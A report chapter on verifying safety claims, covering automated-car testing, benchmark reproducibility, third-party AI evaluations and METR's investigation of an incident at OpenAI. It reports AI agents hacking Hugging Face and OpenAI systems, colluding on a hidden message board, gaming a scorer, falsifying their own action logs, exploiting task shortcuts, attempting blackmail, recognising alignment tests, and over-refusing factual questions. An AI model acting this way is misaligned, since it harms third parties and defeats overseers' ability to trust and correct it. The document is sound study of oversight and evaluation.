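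Whoever chooses the scenarios can also make them too easy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for cars that park themselves, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations for such cars. In one test, the car must stop for the "smallest relevant object" in up to eight awkward places, including just past a bend and at the foot of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test therefore shows whether the car can detect that object in difficult places, but not whether it would detect a smaller child.

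An authority can still object if a maker specifies something too large. The authority also sets the pass marks and may require additional conditions. The 2022 rules call for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

### What a software update does to the evidence

A heater or brake disc changes little after it leaves the factory, except through wear, but a maker can change overnight how an automated car drives. Strictly speaking, the count of test miles used in the formula then has to restart from zero, because the earlier miles belong to a different product.

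If the 100-car fleet received new driving software every month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, a month's driving could only support a claim that the rate was below about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 times the human rate. The fleet could drive for 12.5 years without a death and still not collect enough miles on any one version to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

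Discarding all earlier test evidence after every software update is too strict, since a change to the dashboard icons should not invalidate evidence about how the vehicle responds to pedestrians. A manufacturer can argue that most of the system is unchanged and rerun old scenarios to look for new mistakes. The argument is weaker for software that learns from data, because retraining it to handle roadworks better might also change how it responds to cyclists. How much of the old evidence still applies should be settled in the safety case, because it can't be determined from the number of miles driven.

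EU rules require software covered by the approval to have an identifier. Whenever the vehicle records an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, the record must include the software version that was running. Investigators can then sort incidents by version instead of assuming the fleet always ran the same software. The maker also needs an approved process for managing updates. A regulator that buys its test cars from dealers, as NHTSA does, learns less when the software can change a week later.

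### Counting crashes after launch

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before launch. After launch, the fleet covers far more miles, and the company can count injuries and minor crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Even these were hard to compare with those of human drivers in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and been in 11 crashes. According to Kalra and Paddock, Blanco and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, who studied the fleet independently, found that it might have fewer property-damage-only crashes than human drivers, but they could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

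Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers without a driver and publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Such comparisons can reveal a large improvement fairly quickly. If a fleet had half the human rate of reported injuries, about 27 million miles would give it an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower. Human drivers would be expected to have about 21 reported injuries over that distance but only 0.3 deaths, which is too few to support a similar conclusion about deaths.

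The comparison also depends heavily on which human crash rate is used. American drivers had 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but many minor crashes go unreported, and Kalra and Paddock estimate the true rate at 382. A fleet with 250 crashes per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers against the reported rate but better against the estimate. Robotaxi companies also choose where to operate, whereas the national average includes motorcycles, old cars and icy rural roads. A fair comparison needs human crash rates from similar vehicles on the same streets, and an outside reviewer will usually need the company's records of where and how far its cars drove.

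Human driving has also become safer. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because of better vehicle design. A fleet that beats an old benchmark may therefore not beat current drivers.

Injury counts are weaker evidence about deaths, because cars that brake promptly in city traffic may avoid many minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed. The cars in a fleet also share software, so a single fault or cyberattack could affect many of them at once, and their failures cannot be assumed to be independent. Fleet evidence also becomes available only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Kalra and Paddock favoured pilot projects as an intermediate step, with regulations designed to change as the evidence came in.

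Crash counts leave out some hazards. A driverless car that stops in front of a fire engine could delay a rescue without hitting anything or adding to the company's crash rate. In 2026, the US transport department told developers to fix this problem, warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. City transport officials made the needs of emergency crews a central point in their comments on NHTSA's updated framework for automated vehicles, published in September with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

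## AI benchmark and safety results: what happened when outsiders repeated the tests

An outsider with access to an AI model can repeat a developer's test of a few hundred questions within days. In several well-known cases, the outsider's score was very different from the developer's. This was usually because the two sides had tested different versions of the model or used different methods, not because anyone had misreported a score.

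Most of these cases involve *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems that developers use to compare and advertise their models. Benchmarks mostly measure skill, but developers use similar tests to judge whether a model is dangerous, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Anything that makes a mathematics score hard to repeat can therefore do the same to a safety result.

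### What has to stay the same

A laboratory repeating a heater test needs the same kind of heater and the published standard. For an AI model, the outsider has to match six things:

- The model version, since a company may adjust a model many times and keep the same name.
- The questions, including which edition of a benchmark and which part of it.
- The *harness*, meaning the prompts and software around the model, which determine what tools it can use and what information it keeps from one step to the next.
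- The computing budget, often a limit on *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
- The scoring rules, especially if another AI model marks the answers.
- The number of tries at each question, and whether only the best one counts.

The harness, budget and scoring rules together make up the *test setup*.

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* sets out the instructions that each model receives. The model may reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time. It must submit an answer once the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, and the conversation ends at a million. Only a correct answer earns a point. If an outsider repeated the test with the same problems but cut the limit to 100,000 tokens, a model that needs to reason at length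 would probably score lower.

The number of tries can matter just as much. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 10% chance on every problem would solve about 27% of them in three tries and 57% in eight. The single-try figure may be the useful one for a student's homework, but the eight-try figure is closer to the real risk from a hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked.

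Developers also revise their own published figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed several scores in its GPT-6 Astra announcement within hours of the model's launch in September 2026, then changed some of them back. The score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has 41 unpublished problems, so the initial drop of nearly ten points amounts to four problems. OpenAI attributed such differences to noise and to the exact model version, harness and run.

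An older OpenAI model's score on a hacking test also changed, from 5.5% to 11.5%, because the new figure used a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in its internal test of how often its models make things up. Outsiders could not repeat the test from that description.

### Four results that changed

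The table shows four cases in which two tests of what looked like the same model gave very different results.

| Model and benchmark | Higher result | Lower result | Main known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25%, December 2024 | About 10%, April 2025 | Model version, with possible differences in setup and questions |
| OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, preview version | 41% and 53%, released version | Model version and computing budget |
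| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place, experimental version | 32nd place, released version | Model version |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, adapted setup | 70.3%, standard setup | Harness |

OpenAI first gave a FrontierMath score for o3 when it demonstrated the model in December 2024. The result attracted a lot of attention because models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

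The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch used 290 problems, whereas an earlier edition of the benchmark had 180. If OpenAI used the earlier edition and the two were equally hard, the difference between 25% and 10% is about four times its standard error. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or different problems. The model had also changed, and a member of OpenAI's staff said that the company had optimised the released version more for speed and everyday use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

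Because so many things changed at once, Epoch could not establish whether OpenAI had run its test as described. Epoch's repeat did help with the fourth of the five questions about the heater, whether the deployed item is the same as the tested one. It showed that customers were not getting a model that scored 25% under Epoch's conditions.

The second o3 case is easier to interpret, because the same outside organisation ran both tests. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for most people and were long very hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that the preview version scored 75.7% within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released version did much worse at its low and medium settings.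 OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. Although the testing was independent, the first score was a poor guide to what customers received, because an outside tester can only report on the model that the company provides.

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download. After the site's operators added the released version, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement had called the ranked version experimental, but the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, according to Forlini.

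The visitors' votes were genuine, so watching them vote would have revealed nothing wrong. As with PIP's implants, finding the difference required testing the product that people could get. Such testing is harder when a company serves its model only over the internet, because outsiders never hold a copy.

### The same model in two setups

In the most recent case, the tests used the same model and differed only in the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The alternative harness, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets long.

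GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% without it, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Extra computing does not explain the difference. For the September version of Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapter, against 62.7% for about $26,000 in the standard harness. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work things out again, which adds to the cost.

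The choice of harness can change which model scores highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, which includes scores obtained with adapters, puts Astra first with 100% and Fable 5.2 behind it with 97.7%.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reported that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. ARC Prize answered that settings specific to one provider would make comparisons unfair. Both have a point, since a customer who plans to use a model with its memory switched on wants to know how it performs that way, while someone comparing companies needs a common procedure. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

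The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to comparing the new model's 99.9% with the old model's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score still rose a great deal, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize's run with the adapter answered one of the five questions, whether the test had been run as described, since OpenAI had reported almost the same score for the September model. The standard run partly answers the last question, whether the product behaves the same outside the test, because changing the surrounding software was enough to lower the model's score by 30 points.

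### Confirming a safety result, or testing another way

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes two ways an outsider might examine a developer's safety claim. In *confirmation*, the outsider checks whether the developer's own assessment was done properly and supports the conclusion. In *robustness* testing, the outsider examines the same claim using methods they choose themselves.

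Suppose a developer reports that its model falls just below the threshold for carrying out AI research without help. An outsider could check this by rerunning the tests near the threshold with the same prompts and scoring, and a matching result would support the developer's number. The outsider could also test robustness by giving the model new research tasks that the outsider had designed. If the model succeeded at these, that could show that the developer's tests had missed some of its abilities.

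The Forum says reruns tend to uncover mistakes in running the original test, unexpected sensitivity to prompt wording, and biased scoring. It also admits that an outsider may need a near-identical model and full documentation, which are often hard to get. Sharing some details would expose trade secrets, and models can give different answers to the same question. For these reasons, outsiders usually rerun only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold.

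Outsiders can also check a developer's results without running any tests. In a *methodology review*, they study how the developer designed its tests and whether those tests measure the right thing. For example, a biology test might measure textbook knowledge when the real obstacle to making a weapon is laboratory skill. Of these confirmatory checks, only methodology review directly addresses the first of the five questions, whether the test measures the hazard.

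OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) discusses gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. A criminal can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and improve its dangerous skills, so OpenAI did this retraining itself to estimate how capable the model could become at biology and hacking in the worst case. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment to repeat that work.

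OpenAI instead showed outside assessors its methods, its results and records of the model's attempts over several weeks. Some of the assessors' recommendations led OpenAI to alter the retraining. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The assessors did more than TÜV Rheinland did at PIP, because they examined the safety evidence itself and influenced the experiment before it was finished. But OpenAI still ran every test, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test.

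### When two rivals tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, such as planning an attack. All the models sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator when the scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity. When OpenAI tested the models on factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% in some tests, while OpenAI's own models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

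Neither company repeated the tests behind the other's safety claims, so the exercise could not confirm those claims, but it could look for problems that the developer's own tests might have missed. The comparisons between companies are weaker evidence, because each company had designed its tests while working on its own models and knew how to get good results from those models. OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons. The testers were also direct competitors, which gave them a reason to look hard for faults, but two companies that expect to test each other again might also become lenient.

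### A perfect repeat of a faulty test

An outsider who repeats an AI test with the developer's questions and answer key has no independent way to detect faults in either. If 30% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every problem will score 70% in both the original test and a careful repeat. By contrast, a second laboratory can catch a fault in the first laboratory's thermometer because it uses its own.

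In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After people checked them, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Anyone who repeated the test exactly before June would have reproduced the errors. Both sides of the o3 dispute had used uncorrected editions, so both o3 figures were probably too low.

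All the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking changed little, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors therefore made little difference to a buyer choosing between models. In a safety test with a fixed threshold, however, a faulty answer key would be a serious problem because it would make a dangerous model look less capable than it was.

Errors can also push scores up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read what the model had done and found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Rerunning the tasks with the same automatic scoring, without anyone reading the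 model's work, would probably have produced about 13 hours again.

### Hidden questions

A model can also do well because its training data included the answers. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where published test questions often end up. If a model has memorised the answers to a fraction *c* of the questions and can solve a fraction *q* of the rest, its score is c + (1 − c)q. With c = 20% and q = 10%, it scores 28% every time the published test is repeated, but only 10% on new questions.

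Testers keep some questions hidden so that developers cannot train models on them. They should pick the hidden questions at random from the same pool as the rest, or a lower score might only mean that the hidden questions are harder. They also need to know who has seen which questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns 300 of its original problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI could see those problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back, and acknowledges that Epoch had not made the relationship clear enough. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had promised not to train models on the material, but only verbally. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. A held-back set lets outsiders check the result without relying on that promise.

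When a model runs on its developer's servers, testers have to send their questions there, so it is difficult to keep the questions from the developer. ARC Prize reports top scores only on sets that it keeps private or mostly private, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI offers not to retain some outside testers' data, but they must trust the company to honour this.

Keeping test questions secret also makes mistakes in them harder to find. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 current problems, so most mathematicians could not check the others, and the errors remained for a year and a half after OpenAI demonstrated o3. A tester can reduce this risk by having independent experts check the hidden questions in confidence, or by publishing old questions as new ones replace them.

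### OpenAI's advice to outside testers

In May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which covers how outsiders should test its models and others. It recommends that testers begin with the claim they want to support, because different claims need different setups. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To measure a model's best performance, they should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably assemble. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attacker they are concerned about, within a stated budget.

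The report should then describe the tasks, the model and its settings, the harness, the safeguards, the number of tries and the cost. It should also explain how the testers looked for shortcuts, memorised answers, refusals and broken questions, and what they did about any they found. These details cover nearly everything that was missing or unclear in the o3 dispute.

The advice on budgets is particularly useful for safety. When Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. OpenAI says a score in such a case is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Repeating the test with the same budget would confirm the lower bound but wouldn't show how much more the model can do.

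OpenAI has a commercial interest in strong setups when the test is an advertised benchmark like ARC-AGI-3. It has the opposite interest in tests of dangerous abilities, because a stronger setup makes the model look more dangerous and could delay its release. Its advice on setups is therefore more credible for safety tests than for sales comparisons. However, the advice leaves out a large part of the subject, because OpenAI did not try to settle how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave. Anthropic had tried to do so in 2025.

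An AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could. Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. A model protecting itself would have had a reason to fail on purpose, but GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third. In 52% of the samples, however, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. No samples showed such signs in a comparison without the threat. An outsider who repeated the questions and compared only the scores would have found nearly identical scores and missed these signs.

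## METR's investigation at OpenAI: outside evaluators under company confidentiality terms

Outsiders can't look for signs that a model recognised a test unless the developer shares the model's written reasoning. OpenAI treats this reasoning as commercially sensitive. In July and August 2026, it let three outside researchers read the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs of its models. They worked inside the company and published their findings, but OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report.

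The investigation concerned an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. During the testing, about 700 *agents*, copies of a model that each work on a task alone, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into some of its production systems. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until about a week later.

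### Six days on the premises

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) documents the terms of the visit in unusual detail. METR sent two employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They were *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to non-public systems and records. They arrived about two weeks after the attack and studied the records left from it, whereas a UL witness watches a test as it happens. They planned to stay for two days but returned twice at OpenAI's invitation, for six days in total.

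METR charged no fee, which counts in its favour because auditors in Gujarat reported more accurately under rules that stopped plants from choosing and paying them. But OpenAI had still agreed to let in METR specifically, and METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

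According to The Decoder, after the attack became public, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. OpenAI's terms excluded three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

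OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the team read were from 7 July or later. The agreed period excluded the agents' earlier unauthorised communication, which began in May, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

### How complete was the evidence?

The investigators worked mainly from *transcripts*, which record an agent's actions and reasoning, and from messages that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI supplied much more of this material as the visits went on.

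| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Share of the agents' activity in the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so METR could not tell what the search had missed. A certifier has the same problem when the manufacturer chooses which heater to submit for testing. For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simple search, similar to one METR had proposed, to find every agent in the tests that had used the main message board during the attack.

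METR then checked the new set against the message board. It drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for each message's author. The agents found 99, so METR could claim with 95% confidence that the transcripts included the author for at least 95% of the messages. The transcripts covered a smaller share of the activity because many had gaps.

Other outside reviewers could copy this check, which uses one set of company records to test the completeness of another. It is weaker than searching the company's systems directly, because OpenAI supplied both sets. METR could request data but not retrieve it itself, and it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts, though it saw no sign of redaction.

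The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and closed it to everyone, including OpenAI's own researchers. The team could read what the model had done, but couldn't test whether it behaved differently when given different instructions.

### Who controlled the report

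METR and OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, and that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI received the first draft on 1 August and sent its last redactions and edits on 24 August, two days before publication. Some of its feedback concerned more than confidential information, and METR changed the structure, emphasis and tone as well as making corrections.

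METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Notes in the text mark where other details are missing. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

This statement helps readers because METR could have used it to warn them about an important redaction that OpenAI would not let it describe. But it covers only METR's conclusions, which were limited to the agreed questions. For example, OpenAI removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR noted the gap, and its account of the attack may be no worse for it. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way could badly need that background, but how training produced the behaviour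 was outside the investigation's scope.

METR also acknowledges that its relationship with OpenAI influenced some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. It depends on AI companies' cooperation and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators after future incidents.

### A model that took part in the attack helped to investigate it

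Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident.

Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes. It missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

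METR was also concerned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second analysis agent review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

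A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers could have avoided that problem. Even a weaker model could have reread a random sample of transcripts, and people could have reviewed the cases where its results differed from Sol's.

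### What the outsiders found

OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood added details of how it worked and how many agents used it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

METR and Redwood also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Press reports had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the hacking test, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. The evidence for this motive is the agents' own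 reasoning, much of it selected and summarised by Sol.

Some agents had also falsified entries in the records of their own actions. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more skilful falsification. METR did not learn that these attempts had succeeded until its third visit, after OpenAI had supplied the larger set of transcripts. If the investigation had ended after the two days first planned, the public report would probably have missed this.

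OpenAI published its own report on the same day, covering decisions that METR was not allowed to assess. OpenAI wrote that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that an internal system had been compromised at administrator level. OpenAI took the system offline, added some protections and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. It acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

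The public has only the company's account of these decisions. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but METR did not see the company's report before publication or check its claims. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

### Were the terms too narrow?

Critics argued that three people with a list of seven questions were not enough for an incident of this size. They particularly objected to the end date, because agents later gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. Some said nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. They wanted investigators to have powers closer to those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air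 crashes. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, drew attention to the $400,000 in credits, which meant OpenAI had supplied the main resource for an inquiry into its own agents.

The main defence of the arrangement is that without it there would probably have been no outside investigation. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to make this much detail public. METR praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period and called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI also extended the visit twice and raised the team's rate limit for using its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

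On 3 August, METR asked OpenAI for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report described what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, which was quicker. In its next draft, METR wrote that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the calculation, got a similar answer and invited METR back to see a fuller set. The right to publish a limitation may have given METR some influence over what it saw, but OpenAI still made the final decision about access.

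The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It gives much less evidence of how OpenAI came to train and run models that behaved this way, and the critics are right that the terms prevented METR from finding out. A future agreement could easily fix part of this by letting the investigators choose the dates and add questions after seeing the first evidence.

### Levels of access

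Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it is useful for | An important security risk |
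|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black box | Ask questions and read answers, with basic documentation | Basic checks and finding weaknesses | Someone uses the answers to train a copy |
| 2, grey box | Also see some internal data, such as raw reasoning, and retrain the model | Finding abilities that ordinary questions miss | Someone weakens the safeguards by retraining |
| 3, white box | See the weights, training data and development records, and change the model | The most accurate risk assessment | Someone steals or secretly alters the model |

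The RUSI paper rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest and permission to ask it questions as among the least risky. These ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues expect to revise as evidence comes in.

METR's investigation does not fit neatly into any of the levels. The team read raw reasoning, which belongs to level 2, but could not query the main model, which even level 1 allows. The levels describe access to a model, but an investigator who arrives after an incident also needs logs, internal messages and conversations with staff. An agreement that specifies only "level 2 access" could leave all of those out. An agreement would be safer if it listed the model versions, types of record, dates and people it covers.

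As of May 2026, no international standard covered giving outsiders access to frontier models. Each company and evaluator negotiated its own terms, and people used the same words for different amounts of access.

### Secure rooms and remote accounts

Evaluators working at a company's premises can read material that the company would never send out, but once they leave they depend on what they remembered to write down. After METR's first visit, OpenAI sent the team members their unfinished draft and some supporting material to edit elsewhere, but they couldn't go back to the transcripts whenever a question came up. They lost track of which agent had written one passage they quoted. They also could not confirm whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment, because they added that story after leaving.

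Remote access makes it easier to go back and check, and suits work that lasts for months. But it also creates an account that somebody could steal or forget to close. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, limited permissions and accounts that expire automatically. For the most sensitive material, they suggest environments from which evaluators cannot export anything, so an outsider could run an agreed test on a model's weights but not copy them.

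They also recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the logs. This helps to detect theft, but it can also show a company which transcripts worry an evaluator before there is a draft to discuss. A company could reduce this problem by giving the logs to a security team that doesn't report to the people under investigation.

### Non-disclosure agreements and redactions

Non-disclosure agreements vary widely in how much control they give a company. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's worst-case retraining of gpt-oss under an agreement that required the company to review and approve the public post. This kind of approval power allows a company to block an evaluator's conclusions as well as the release of confidential information.

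METR had better terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models with access to the models' reasoning, and each company received a private report. According to METR, the companies could then decide which non-public evidence it could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report. A company could therefore still withhold a damaging fact from the public.

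METR's work with Anthropic included reviewing the company's redactions. In 2025, METR read the evidence behind an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, then said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. For a review in 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers cannot see the missing passages, but METR has compared the public and full versions.

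Evaluators can also list the types of material they left out. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato replied that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. A list like this is little burden to the company and lets readers ask about specific omissions.

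The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, proposes stricter rules. More than 100 people signed it, including a METR employee and the heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit from better access. OpenAI's arrangement with METR in August met some of the letter's five conditions better than others.

| Condition in the letter | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
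|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and take no reward that depends on their findings | No fee, but free credits; OpenAI could redact the report and comment on its tone |
| Companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly | Three people from two organisations wrote one report |
| Companies redact only to protect critical interests, within a time limit | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
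| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR's future access still depended on good relations with companies |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged staff | Raw transcripts and interviews, but no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |

The letter appeared three weeks after METR's report, so OpenAI had not broken any promise to follow the letter. The letter allows redactions for intellectual property, customers' sensitive data, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of the redactions in METR's report, so the new rules might have allowed a number of them. The letter limits such redactions to "critical interests", but it does not say who would decide which interests are critical. If the company decides, the limit would change little. An outside lawyer or second evaluator who could read both the redacted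 and unredacted versions would make it much harder for the company to interpret the limit too loosely.

Under one condition proposed in the letter, companies would let evaluators talk to their boards promptly and without filtering. This would matter even if the public report stayed heavily redacted, because a board can read trade secrets that the public can't and can order management to act on a finding.

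### What employees can tell an evaluator

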